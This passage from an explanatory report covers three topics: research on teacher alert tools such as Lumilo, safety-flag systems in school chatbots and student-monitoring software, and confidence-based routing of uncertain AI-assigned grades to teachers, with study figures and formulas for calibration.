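The experiment only partly supports the obvious explanation, that the alerts led teachers to visit weaker students and the visits helped those students learn. Classes were randomly assigned to get the alerts, but teachers' visits to students were not random, so the visits could have accompanied the gains without causing them.

Karumbaiah and colleagues found a link between detail screens and learning in data from 173 students and six teachers with the glasses, but it does not fit this explanation well. Visits, which they had expected to matter most, added nothing detectable to their model, and opening the screen explained only a further 3.1% of the variation in learning gains.

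One possible reason is that the teachers didn't always need to walk over. A teacher named Mawhinney told The Hechinger Report about reminding a student to apply a negative to both sides of an equation: "I could help them from across the room." The glasses would not have recorded that help as a visit, but they recorded one whenever a teacher came within four feet of a student, even just to look over the student's shoulder or praise finished work. Opening the detail screen is also an imperfect measure, because some teachers opened several high achievers' screens in a row to judge the class's progress.

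Karumbaiah and colleagues also used an automatic procedure to choose which measures to keep in the model, which tends to make those measures look stronger than they are. The finding is a reason to doubt that a count of visits measures good help, but it is weaker grounds for telling teachers to open more screens.

### Whom teachers return to, and how long the help lasts

In *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects*, Jin, Jackson and colleagues (2026) examined whether teachers keep going back to the same students and whether students who get help do better days later. A two-day experiment is too short to show either. Their study used logs from 339 students working with the MATHia maths tutor in 14 American classes, where teachers had a dashboard with a button to record that they had helped someone. The data appear to be the same as in *Who to Help?*, minus one class.

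The researchers also interviewed nine maths teachers, who described trying to spread their attention fairly. One thought that a student who had already had help twice in a lesson should probably get one-to-one support later. In the logs, however, teachers recorded helping students in 6.8% of the sessions where the student had earlier recorded help, compared with 2.6% where the student had none. Earlier help still raised the odds of more help after the researchers allowed for idleness, class size and differences between students and classes.

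As in *Who to Help?*, idleness prompted teachers to help at the time, but students who had been idle in one session were slightly less likely to get help in the next. Teachers seem to deal with idleness on the spot, but check again on students they have helped. Returning to the same students need not be unfair, since some need help every week. Jin and colleagues suggest that dashboards could show which students a teacher hasn't visited for a while, so that the teacher can decide whether there is a reason.

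Students tended to acquire more new skills in sessions where they got help, though the correlation was weak (about 0.13). Help in one session did not predict more new skills in the next. The help may have got students past one obstacle without changing how they approached later problems, which were often on a different topic. Some teachers may have just given the answer. Teachers also chose to help students who were making less progress, which can hide a real benefit of the help.

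The researchers' measure of new skills is another reason for caution. They counted a skill as acquired once their model predicted a more than 80% chance of a correct answer. But the model raised the odds of success by the same amount after every practice attempt, right or wrong. The measure therefore depends heavily on how much a student practised, and would barely reflect help that let a student understand more from each problem without doing more problems.

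The study also recorded help in only 364 of the 9,565 student sessions, about 4%, even though the researchers had picked classes whose teachers used the button relatively often. Many brief visits must be missing from the record. The study gives good reason to test students again some weeks after an experiment like Lumilo's, but it does not show that the effect of a teacher's help wears off by the next lesson.

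### Showing data, raising alerts and giving advice

Lumilo raises alerts but leaves the teacher to decide what to do about them. Some dashboards do less than this, and others do more. Suppose four students are discussing a text and one has spoken for eight of the last ten minutes. A "mirroring" dashboard shows each student's speaking time. An "alerting" dashboard compares those times with some idea of good group work and flags the imbalance. A "guiding" dashboard also suggests a response, such as asking the quiet students to summarise what they have heard.

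*Studying teacher withitness in the wild* (Kasepalu, Chejara and colleagues, 2023) compared such designs in real classrooms with 24 teachers. "Withitness" is an old term for a teacher's ability to notice what is happening in a room and act on it. Students discussed a task face to face and wrote in a shared document. In one condition, their teacher had no extra information. In the second, the teacher had a mirroring dashboard that showed speaking time, turn-taking and writing activity. In the third, the teacher also had an AI assistant that named problems in teaching terms and suggested what to do.

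Teachers became more aware of what was going on when they got the mirroring dashboard. Their workload fell more when they also had the assistant, and they felt less frustrated and more accomplished. This difference is plausible because teachers can learn something new from data, but someone still has to interpret it, and the assistant took over part of that work. However, a lighter workload is not always a good sign, because teachers may also feel less burdened when they accept the assistant's interpretation without checking it.

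The study was a quasi-experiment without full random assignment, so the conditions weren't strictly comparable. Because teachers received alerts and advice together, the study doesn't show which of them reduced the workload. The main results also concern how teachers felt and what they noticed, and students don't necessarily learn more when their teacher is calmer and better informed.

Advice should be most useful when many students need help at once. At Lumilo's average of 24 seconds a visit, a teacher could in theory visit 12 stuck students in about five minutes. But the twelfth would wait nearly that long, and some will need much more than 24 seconds. The teacher can't tell from a list of names which students to leave for now. More detail on the screen may make the choice harder. Holstein and Aleven cite an experiment outside education in which seeing more of a model's workings made people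 worse at catching its errors, apparently because they had too much to take in.

Group work may sometimes help a student more than a visit from the teacher. One of the nine teachers Jin and colleagues interviewed said that students could solve 70% of their problems with teammates, and most of the nine preferred that students try this first. An alert system that counts only the teacher's visits would show a student as still waiting even when a classmate is giving them good help.

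### Reports for the next lesson

When teachers read a report after class, they don't have to respond immediately. The report comes too late to help a student who was stuck during the lesson, but teachers can use it to change the next lesson for the whole class, as teachers did with homework reports from ASSISTments. One teacher in Jin and colleagues' interviews used dashboard data to reorganise groups every two weeks.

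It is hard to tell whether reading such reports helps students, because teachers who read them may be more diligent in other ways. One experiment addressed this problem with teachers who were new to an online platform. After they created an assignment, some saw a pop-up urging them to look at the report on it, and others did not. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, the researchers could use the pop-up to estimate the effect of reading the report. They found that reading it increased the share of students who completed the next assignment, but had no significant effect on the share who started it or on a measure of how much students' performance improved.

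So reading a report may lead teachers to get more students to finish their work, for example by following up with those who stopped halfway. That is useful, but a completed assignment is weaker evidence of learning than Lumilo's separate maths test.

Dashboards can also change which students get the teacher's attention. Jin and colleagues cite 2023 classroom research by Carolien Knoop-van Campen, Alyssa Wise and Inge Molenaar, which found that dashboards can spread teachers' feedback more evenly across students at different levels. But teachers without the Lumilo glasses already divided their time fairly evenly between stronger and weaker students, and the glasses shifted more of that time to the weaker ones. Whether more even feedback is an improvement depends on which students were getting more before, and on whether those who now get more can use it.

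Teachers given the same report won't all give the same feedback. Jin and colleagues describe large differences in how teachers consult dashboards, interpret them and act on them, citing Knoop-van Campen and Molenaar's earlier work from 2020 among other studies. Those differences matter a great deal in studies with so few teachers.

### Few teachers and few independent tests

The Lumilo experiment had 286 students, but the researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual students, and only eight teachers taught them. One teacher who adapted to the glasses unusually well could therefore noticeably affect the result. All eight were experienced and already knew AI tutors, so the experiment provides little evidence about new or supply teachers. The team had also refined Lumilo through four pilot studies with 14 teachers before the experiment, which is good design practice, but a school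 that buys a finished product won't have its designers adjusting it to the school's own classes.

Independent replications are scarce. Vincent Aleven, who helped build Lumilo, co-wrote the replay study, the analysis of detail screens and the study of repeated help. Researchers who know a tool well are often the only ones able to test it at first, but they may choose settings where it works and give teachers more support than a school could. The pandemic postponed a large national study that Holstein had planned for April 2020.

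Aleven now leads work on a successor, Lumilo 2. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) describes a grant of $1,993,956 that runs from July 2024 to June 2027. The project will involve about 60 American maths classes for students aged roughly 11 to 14, and will use both Lynnette and MATHia, a commercial tutor. Those classes have to cover the pilots and two experiments, so each experiment might not be much larger than the one in 2018.

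One experiment will randomly assign classes to live analysis or to a version that does not update during the lesson. This comes close to comparing alerts with reports. Teachers in both groups will have a tool, so the comparison should also be less affected by students behaving better simply because they can see the teacher wearing one.

The other experiment will give every teacher live information and, in one of its two conditions, add recommendations on whom to help and how. It can separate the value of advice from that of awareness, which Kasepalu and colleagues' comparison could not. The researchers also plan to measure students' motivation, confidence in maths and sense of belonging, which may show whether students come to see the glasses as help or as surveillance.

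## Safety flags from students' conversations with AI

Some of the messages students write to school chatbots suggest that a student is in danger, and many of these chatbots have software that looks for such messages and alerts an adult. These safety flags depend on a detector and a threshold, as Lumilo's question mark did, but their errors are far more serious. A stuck student whom a maths tutor overlooks loses part of a lesson and can still raise a hand, but if a chatbot's detector misses a student who is planning suicide, there may be no other chance to intervene. False alarms are also more serious, because a mistaken safety flag can lead to a call home, a summons to the principal's office or an arrest, rather than a brief, unneeded visit to a student's desk.

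### From the message to an adult

Suppose a 14-year-old is using a history chatbot at home at 9.40 on a Thursday evening and types, "I don't see the point of being here any more." The software passes the message to a classifier, a model that scores how well the text fits categories such as self-harm, violence and sexual content. If a score is high enough, the software raises a flag and usually gives it a severity level, which determines who is alerted.

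A high score does not necessarily mean serious danger. Khanmigo, the non-profit Khan Academy's chatbot tutor, gets its scores from OpenAI's moderation tool. According to Khan Academy's *How are administrators alerted to moderated Khanmigo chats?*, content with a high-confidence score triggers the more serious kind of alert. But a classifier can give a crude joke a higher score than a quiet, ambiguous sentence like the 14-year-old's, even though the sentence may be more worrying.

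The surrounding conversation can help show whether a message warrants a flag. According to MagicSchool's *Student Moderations*, the school tool considers the assignment and earlier messages, and tries to distinguish personal feelings from academic work. Neither an essay about suicide in *Romeo and Juliet* nor the complaint "this homework is killing me" should raise a flag.

Products differ in what the student sees next. Chat for Schools stops responding on the topic but lets the student carry on with other work, according to Skill Struck's *What Happens When a Student Is Flagged for Self-Harm or Violent Language*. MagicSchool lets each school district choose, for each category, whether to only flag the message or to show the student a reply the district has written. SchoolAI says its chatbot responds with empathy and encourages the student to talk to a trusted adult.

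An alert may go to a teacher, a counsellor, an administrator or a parent, and some companies have their own staff check it first. Playlab collects ordinary flags into an email every 72 hours but sends self-harm alerts immediately, and schools can't turn off the self-harm alerts. Flint sends emails only about self-harm. By default they go to whoever created the workspace or group, who may not be the right person to respond.

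A student who writes that a stepfather hits them is in danger but hasn't mentioned self-harm. Unless the classifier treated the message as self-harm anyway, Flint would send no email about it, and it could wait up to three days at Playlab. MagicSchool's published list has no separate category for it, though it might count as emotional distress. The tool in Kira Learning's *AI Companion* does notify the class teacher when a student says someone is hurting them.

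### Khanmigo, SchoolAI and MagicSchool

The table summarises the companies' own accounts of their products, including SchoolAI's *Student Safety*. These accounts describe how the alerts should work and are not independent tests.

| | Khanmigo | SchoolAI | MagicSchool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds of alert | Standard and high-severity | Well-being, threats of violence, inappropriate content | Urgent and flagged |
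| Who gets an email | The teacher, plus administrators in severe cases if the district adds them | The teacher who started the session, plus anyone the school adds | People the district or school chooses |
| What staff can open | The full conversation | The full conversation, live | The flagged conversation |

In SchoolAI, an alert appears at the top of the teacher's live screen, in a running list beside it and in the student's chat. The teacher can open the message that triggered it, read the whole conversation and pause the chat. Dismissing the alert clears it from the top of the screen but not from the list. SchoolAI deliberately flags too much, reasoning that a teacher can quickly recognise a harmless conversation. MagicSchool puts more emphasis on limiting alerts so that important ones don't get lost. Neither help page gives a rate of false alarms or misses, so a school can't tell from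 them how well either approach works.

If Khanmigo flags a conversation while a student is working on an assignment, the teacher who set it gets the alert. Otherwise, the main teachers of all the student's linked classes get it, according to Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?*. If a student has six teachers, all six could read the same disclosure, and each might assume that another was dealing with it. The emails to teachers also have the same format whatever the severity, so a swear word and a suicide threat look alike in the inbox. Administrators get clearly labelled emails about serious cases, but only if someone has added them to the list of recipients.

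### What England expects of a chatbot

*Generative AI* (2025), from England's Department for Education, contains product safety standards that set out what suppliers should build. An update on 19 January 2026 added sections on mental health, emotional development, cognitive development and manipulation. Schools Week reports that Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, linked the changes to high-profile cases involving chatbots and self-harm. The standards are non-statutory, so the word "must" in them does not by itself create a legal duty.

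The Department for Education says a product for students must log their prompts and the AI's responses, and must alert local supervisors when a student reaches harmful content or tries to. It also expects the product to alert staff to any disclosure that suggests a safeguarding issue, which would cover the student whose stepfather hits them. Under the same expectations, the school should enter the details of its designated safeguarding lead, the person responsible for child protection, before the product goes live. The product should then send high-risk alerts to that person within an agreed time. Khanmigo's default setup would not meet this expectation, because no administrator gets alerts until someone adds one.

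The mental-health section contains only expectations. Products should detect references to suicide, self-harm and mental illness, and patterns such as a sudden increase in requests for help, more use at night or repeated refusal to end a session. They should respond in proportion, from suggesting support pages to alerting the safeguarding lead. They should always direct a distressed student to human help, such as a teacher, relative, friend or crisis service, and avoid any suggestion of secrecy.

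The Department also wants suppliers to prevent emotional dependence. Products should not build personal relationships with students or, outside a role-play exercise, present themselves as having a personality. They should detect repeated greetings, reluctance to leave and personal disclosures, and notify the safeguarding lead of worrying patterns. They should also have time limits that students can't bypass. Once a student reaches the limit, the session should end and stay closed until a teacher or administrator resets it.

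Most of these signs have innocent explanations. A student who suddenly starts using the chatbot late at night may be in crisis or may have an exam the next day. The Department doesn't set thresholds for the signs or say how long the "agreed timescale" should be, so two products could both follow the standards and behave very differently. The standards also say that teachers should get reports on how personally each student engages with the chatbot, but not the content itself. Suppliers should store only the minimum information needed for monitoring and safeguarding, restrict access to authorised staff and use the information for nothing else.

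### False alarms and their consequences

The best evidence on what happens after a flag comes from software that scans nearly everything students write on school accounts, including conversations with chatbots. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes how Gaggle does this for about six million American students. An algorithm picks out worrying text and sends a screenshot to Gaggle's staff, who alert the school if they think the problem might be serious.

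Even with that human check, most alerts in one district proved unnecessary. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle alerted schools in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Because real crises are rare, even a good detector is likely to produce a large share of false alarms. Officials also said that the software had found dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The figures don't measure how many threats it missed.

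In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of the district. At one arts school, it flagged about a quarter of students. One of them had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene, and thought that was "a bit much". A counsellor at another school valued even false alarms as a chance to meet students. Both reactions are reasonable when a flag leads to a conversation.

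In August 2023, a 13-year-old in Tennessee was chatting with friends who had teased her about her complexion by calling her Mexican. She replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her mother, they strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. The software correctly detected a threat in the message but did not take into account why she had written it. A state law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so a teacher who knew her had little chance to intervene. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the software as intended.

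In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those students may have been in immediate danger. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic. The American Academy of Pediatrics warns that biased algorithms can misjudge the risk for some groups, and that alerts may bring students of colour, whom schools already discipline disproportionately, into contact with the police.

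### Missed disclosures

Schools rarely learn when a system fails to flag a student in trouble, so the best way to find these failures is to pose as such a student. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, ran a test of this kind with psychiatrists at Stanford between January and April 2026 and reported it in *AI Mental Health Apps*. The test included two apps that schools provide for student well-being. In Alongside, students talk to a chatbot, which leads them through a set of questions if the risk seems high and alerts school staff. In Sonar, students exchange texts with trained human coaches while an AI suggests replies and flags concerns.

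When the testers simulated a crisis, a real person contacted the test account's guardian and the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. But Alongside also labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None". That may be worse than no alert, because a counsellor who sees the label has a reason not to read the conversation. Common Sense Media also warned that Sonar's coaches might come to approve the AI's suggestions without thinking, a form of automation bias that could do serious harm in this setting. The test involved only a few simulated crises, so it can't show how often either app would respond that quickly.

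Common Sense Media found much weaker alerts in a consumer product. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for between a few minutes and an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI disputed the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before notifications can work. Some of the test accounts had not been linked that long, but others had, so the delay does not seem to explain every missing alert.

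The test produced two alerts across 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted a crisis resource in the psychiatrists' view. These figures don't give a miss rate, because all the prompts came from one account and a parent doesn't need an alert for each prompt to know that something is wrong. Both alerts arrived within an hour. In an earlier test on another account, one alert arrived three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it.

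These tests did not cover Khanmigo, SchoolAI or MagicSchool. A school considering one of those products could run a small version of the tests by typing a few agreed messages from a test account and recording which ones reach staff and how quickly.

### When the alert arrives at night

The 14-year-old's message at 9.40 p.m. may produce an email within a minute, but the teacher may not open it until morning, or until Monday if the student writes on a Friday. MagicSchool sends alerts at any hour, and students can use a chatbot room overnight if the teacher leaves it open. SchoolAI lets some customers limit its student assistant to set hours, such as 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., so that no alert goes unattended. This helps the school more than it helps a student who is desperate at 9.40 p.m. and may turn instead to a consumer chatbot with no connection to the school.

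Many companies monitor students at night without reporting that they have staff who check the results. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Twelve said they monitored students around the clock, but only six reported having a human review team, so at least six of the twelve advertised no human reviewers. Two companies reported that their own staff responded to crises.

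Gaggle phones school officials if danger seems imminent and, in rare cases when nobody answers, may ask the police to check on the student. The need for a fast response can also weaken privacy. Vancouver's schools accidentally gave reporters links to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents, which opened without a password. Gaggle's links now require a login after 72 hours, but they still open without one until then because staff often receive alerts on their phones late at night. A school with nobody on call could at least have the chatbot tell students that no one will read their message before morning and give them a crisis line number.

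### A disclosure in a teacher's inbox

A history teacher who opens that email may not be trained to talk to a student about suicide. The companies mostly leave the next step to the school. MagicSchool refers staff to their district's procedures, and Kira Learning reminds American teachers that many states legally require them to report suspected abuse or suicidal thoughts. The teacher's main job is then to quickly tell someone who can assess the risk, and including that person's name in the alert would help.

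Alerting the safeguarding lead, as England does, avoids some of the delay. But in a large school the lead may never have met the student, while the history teacher may know that the class is writing diary entries by soldiers in the trenches. It makes sense to alert both, so that the teacher can supply the context and the safeguarding lead, who is trained for this, can decide what to do.

Neither can do much if the school has no one to provide help. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a 2023 study of monitoring software by the research organisation RAND, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts would not improve suicide prevention without enough counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, roughly as much as employing one extra counsellor.

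### What students keep to themselves

Some students write less once they know that adults read what they write. Zoe Reiland, a student in Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period, after learning about Gaggle. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. A Vancouver counsellor said the software was good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students find ways round it once they know it is flagging them. If they move to an unmonitored chatbot, the school will get fewer alerts, which could look like an improvement in students' well-being.

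Other students may write because they know someone is reading. Near Seattle, a middle-school student who may have been a trafficking victim used Gaggle to communicate with staff, which the district's former superintendent described as the student's way of asking for help. Counsellors also say that alerts have led them to students whose families didn't know anything was wrong. The argument for monitoring is especially strong when the school provides the chatbot. Everyone would expect a teacher to act if a student told them about suicidal thoughts, and it is hard to see why a school should ignore the same words typed to its software. Families may also hold schools' technology responsible. *Lawsuit Blames a School-Issued Chromebook for Student’s Mental Health Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports on a case involving a 13-year-old who used Google's Gemini chatbot on a school laptop.

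Most of the students whose writing the software reads have done nothing to prompt it, and the privacy argument starts there. Students in Lawrence are suing their district over what their complaint calls "drag-net searches and seizures", the Lawrence Journal-World reports. Boudreaux argues that teenagers need a private space to make mistakes and go through hard feelings without adults stepping in. Alerts can also reveal things students had good reason to hide. The documents from Vancouver potentially outed at least six students to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, most staff surveyed found Gaggle helpful, but the school board dropped it in 2023 after hearing that an alert had outed a student to an unsupportive family. O'Daffer and Bloss point out that students who own no other device have the least chance of avoiding the software.

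Evidence on outcomes doesn't settle the argument. The RAND study found little evidence of either benefits or risks, and Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that monitoring measurably reduces suicide or violence. But the two sides disagree less about monitoring a school chatbot than about software that scans a laptop day and night. A school can tell students, before they type anything, that staff may read their conversations with the chatbot, and it can limit access to those conversations to the few people who need it. The school has a much weaker claim to read a diary that a student keeps at home.

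Alongside handles part of this well. When a conversation becomes serious, it tells students that the counsellor will see their answers to its questions about risk, but not the earlier chat. It then asks whether they want to add a message.

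## Sending uncertain grades to the teacher

The maths teacher with 150 homework answers could save most of an evening by reading only the 12 with the least certain scores, but if the software misjudges which scores are uncertain, the teacher will read the wrong answers. A written explanation doesn't prove that its mark is right, so designers look for other signs of doubt, such as the probabilities inside the model or changes in the mark when the model grades the same answer again.

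### How a mark gets a confidence score

To grade a question worth three marks, a simple grader asks a language model for a mark and accepts whatever it writes. A team at Stockholm University also checks how likely the model is to write each possible mark. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a conference next February, presents a system that uses the method and has a screen for teachers.

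The software gives the model the question and the student's answer, then calculates a raw score for each of the marks 0, 1, 2 and 3. The raw score is a log-likelihood, a negative number that lies closer to zero the more likely the mark is. A formula called temperature scaling turns the raw scores into probabilities:

probability of a mark = exp(its raw score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(raw score ÷ T) over all possible marks

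The exponential function, exp, makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a single number the designers choose. The mark with the highest probability becomes the predicted mark, and that probability is the confidence score.

Here is how it might work for one answer, with invented raw scores.

| Mark | Raw score | Probability if T = 1 | Probability if T = 2 |
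| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −5.0 | 1% | 6% |
| 1 | −1.5 | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | −1.0 | 57% | 44% |
| 3 | −3.0 | 8% | 16% |

The predicted mark is 2 in both columns because changing the temperature never changes which mark is most probable. But a higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so the confidence drops from 57% to 44%. With a threshold of 50%, the software would accept the mark at T = 1 and send the answer to the teacher at T = 2.

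The team therefore sets T with the help of answers that a teacher has already marked. The aim is calibration, which means that the confidence matches how often the grader is right. If a well-calibrated grader has about 70% confidence in each of 100 marks, about 70 of them should agree with the teacher's. To measure how far a grader falls short, researchers sort its marks into bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of marks that were right:

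calibration error = the sum, over all bands, of (share of answers in the band) × (gap between share right and average confidence)

Suppose 60 of 100 marks have an average confidence of 90% but only 80% of them are right, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 60% and 55% of them are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. Researchers generally accept anything below 0.1. The software tries a long list of temperatures and keeps the one with the smallest error.

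On answers from a data mining course, this reduced the error from 0.270 to 0.094. Raikote and colleagues describe untreated models as heavily overconfident, with confidence near 99% even for wrong marks. That is hard to reconcile with the best temperature for this course, 0.337, because a temperature below 1 makes a grader more confident. On two other sets of answers, from school science and engineering, the best temperature was above 1. So a setting that suits one course could worsen the confidence scores for another.

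To route uncertain grades to a teacher, a grader has to give wrong marks lower confidence than right ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A grader that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a teacher decide which answers to read.

### What each threshold catches

The team tested CHiLLER on 180 answers that were new to the grader, taken from a spring 2025 exam in a master's course on data mining. They compared its marks with the teacher's on every answer. Without routing, the grader matched the teacher on 134 answers, was one mark off on 34, and was off by two or more marks on 12, which the team counted as large errors.

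| Threshold | Answers the teacher reads | Large errors among them | Marks accepted unread | Accepted marks that are wrong | Large errors accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No routing | 0 | 0 | 180 | 46 | 12 |
| 0.45 | 19 | 8 | 161 | 34 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 29 | 9 | 151 | 27 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 53 | 11 | 127 | 17 | 1 |

The confidence scores help identify the answers that the grader is likely to misgrade. At the threshold of 0.50, which the researchers fixed in advance, the teacher reads 16% of the answers and finds 75% of the large errors. The grader agreed exactly with the teacher on only 34.5% of the answers it referred, compared with 82.1% of those it accepted.

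Later errors take more reading to find than the first ones. At 0.45, the teacher reads 19 answers and finds eight large errors, or one for every two or three answers. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 means reading 24 more answers to find two more large errors, which takes 48 minutes at two minutes an answer. Of the other 22 answers, eight would have marks that were wrong by one and 14 would need no change. One large error would remain among the 127 answers the teacher had not read.

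The 0.50 threshold leaves 27 wrong marks out of 151, 24 of which are off by one. That may be good enough for practice questions, but on a final exam several such errors could add up to a different grade. The 75% figure is also unreliable because it is based on only 12 errors, and a different set of 180 answers could easily have given a noticeably better or worse result.

A more practical problem is how much marking the test relied on before routing could save any work. Raikote and colleagues describe a workflow in which the teacher grades "a small seed batch" of the new exam to adapt the grader. In their test, that batch had 657 answers, and they used another 139 to set the temperature. A person had therefore marked 796 of the exam's 976 answers, about 82%, leaving only 180 for routing. An exam board with tens of thousands of answers could mark that many first, but a teacher with 150 answers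 couldn't. The test doesn't show how well a much smaller batch would work.

CHiLLER makes the decision easy to inspect. In one example, the screen shows an answer with a predicted mark of 1 out of 3 and a confidence of 0.34. It highlights the words that most influenced the mark, and the teacher can confirm or change the mark and add a comment. The teacher can also move the threshold. Calculating the confidence takes almost no extra computation, because it comes from the same calculation as the mark.

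### How much the software can mark alone

In the earlier paper, the researchers examined how many answers an automated grader could mark alone while agreeing with human markers about as well as human markers agree with each other. They took this to mean a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.80. In their main result, CHiL(L)Grader automatically marked 35% to 65% of answers at this level.

The detailed results are more mixed. The grader accepted 35% of one batch of 131 data mining answers, and kappa was 0.882 on the accepted answers and 0.535 on the rest. It at first accepted more than 90% of the engineering answers, but kappa stayed below 0.70. When the researchers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 for the last batch, the grader accepted 45% and kappa rose to 0.840.

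The third set contains answers to science questions from children in grades 3 to 6, and is the closest to ordinary school work. The grader accepted between 36% and 48% of the answers in three successive batches, with kappas of 0.764, 0.410 and 0.715, all below 0.80. All the questions were new to the grader, which makes the test harder but also more realistic, since teachers often write their own questions.

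CHiL(L)Grader also learns from the teacher's corrections. For example, it might give an answer 3 out of 5 with 40% confidence and send it to the teacher, who changes the mark to 4. The software retrains on that correction, along with some older examples so that it doesn't lose what it learned before. When a similar answer comes up later, it might predict 4 with 80% confidence and accept the mark. No teacher took part in the experiment, though. The researchers used the marks already in the data as the corrections, which assumes that a teacher gets every referred answer right.

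Both systems use Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024 that a university can run on its own computers without sending students' answers elsewhere. Larger and newer models make fewer mistakes, as a Swiss physics exam discussed below shows, but they tend to be available only as paid services that don't allow this kind of retraining.

### Other signs that a mark is doubtful

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, compared three ways of measuring a model's confidence on 4,562 school science answers. The model, a small open one called gpt-oss-20b, had only to decide whether each answer was correct. The researchers:

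- asked the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1
- calculated the probability of its decision from inside the model, much as the Stockholm team did
- ran it repeatedly and counted how often it made the same decision.

The internal probability was the worst guide to which decisions were right. Cong and colleagues suggest that it mostly reflects how likely the model was to use that wording. The Stockholm team got better results with a similar measure, possibly because it had trained its grader on marked answers from the same course. Agreement between runs had the lowest average calibration error of any method in the study, 0.029, but a school that looked only at this average would miss errors of up to 0.28 in some confidence bands.

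None of these measures accounts for answers that are hard for anyone to mark, so the researchers added a fourth signal. They grouped answers with similar meanings and checked whether human markers had given the answers in each group the same verdict. A new answer that resembles a group with mixed verdicts is probably ambiguous, even if the model's confidence is high. A score combining all four signals with the length of the answer worked best.

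Without routing, the model graded 70.4% of answers correctly. When the researchers set aside the 40% with the lowest combined scores, it graded about 90% of the rest correctly. At those rates, the maths teacher would still have to read 60 of the 150 homework answers. About nine of the 90 grades the teacher accepted would be wrong, compared with about 44 if the teacher accepted all 150.

Agreement between repeated runs is probably the easiest signal to use, because it works with any model and requires no access to its internals. Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, tested it on a university programming course with 46 students and 130 questions. Each model graded every answer 20 times. The most common mark became the prediction, and the software flagged the answer if fewer than 70% of the runs had given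 that mark. Replacing the flagged marks with human ones made the marks more accurate, and would have taken 40% to 90% less human time than marking everything by hand.

But the models often marked students too harshly, and taking the most common of 20 marks reduced that bias without removing it. Under one rubric, the grader had to deduct a point if a student didn't "explicitly" mention division by zero. An earlier version of the grader often deducted the point from students who had written that you can't divide by 0, and it misgraded 45% of the answers to that question. After the researchers reworded the rubric, the error rate was 14%, though the models were also different. If a model applies an instruction too literally, it may do so in all 20 runs, and the unanimous result will look certain.

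Repeated runs worked less well in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026), in which a Belgian team used GPT-5.1 to grade short tests in two undergraduate courses. They ran it five times on each answer and took the highest mark, so that students would not lose points because of a chance low score. They tried several ways of measuring how much the five marks differed, but found no stable threshold that separated harmless variation from real mistakes, so a person checked every mark.

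The two studies may be compatible. Five runs give a much rougher measure than 20, and the Belgian tests used a ten-point scale, on which small differences are common. A signal can also reduce errors overall and still be too unreliable for deciding which individual marks need no check.

Six experienced graders who checked every answer still took about 23% less time with the AI's marks and reasons than without them, although the study was small and the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 41%. In about 3% of comparisons, or four or five in a set of 150 answers, the AI's mark differed from a human's by more than any two human graders differed from each other. Routing could replace a full check only if it reliably found those few answers. Whether a teacher who reads everything would notice them is a separate question.

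Students can also flag doubtful marks. Avalon, a system included in Raikote and colleagues' survey of earlier work, sends the teacher the items that students dispute. Students know what they meant by an answer, which a confidence score cannot capture. But they have little reason to dispute a mark that is too high, and those who are shy or assume the computer is right may not dispute one that is too low. Disputes are therefore useful alongside routing but a poor replacement for it.

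### Three AI systems and one physics exam

Most of these studies used models well behind today's best. *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) shows how much difference a newer model can make by comparing three AI scoring systems on the same 252 handwritten university thermodynamics exams from ETH Zurich. Students sat the exam in January 2024, and teaching assistants marked it by hand.

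The first two systems, from studies published in 2024 and 2025, transcribed the handwriting and described the diagrams in text before another model assigned the marks. The 2026 system gave GPT-6 Astra the scanned pages themselves, along with the questions, worked solutions and a rubric of 95 criteria.

Kortemeyer measured agreement with R², the share of the variation in the AI's totals that a straight-line relationship with the assistants' totals accounts for. R² runs from 0 to 1.

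| | 2024 system | 2025 system | 2026 system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
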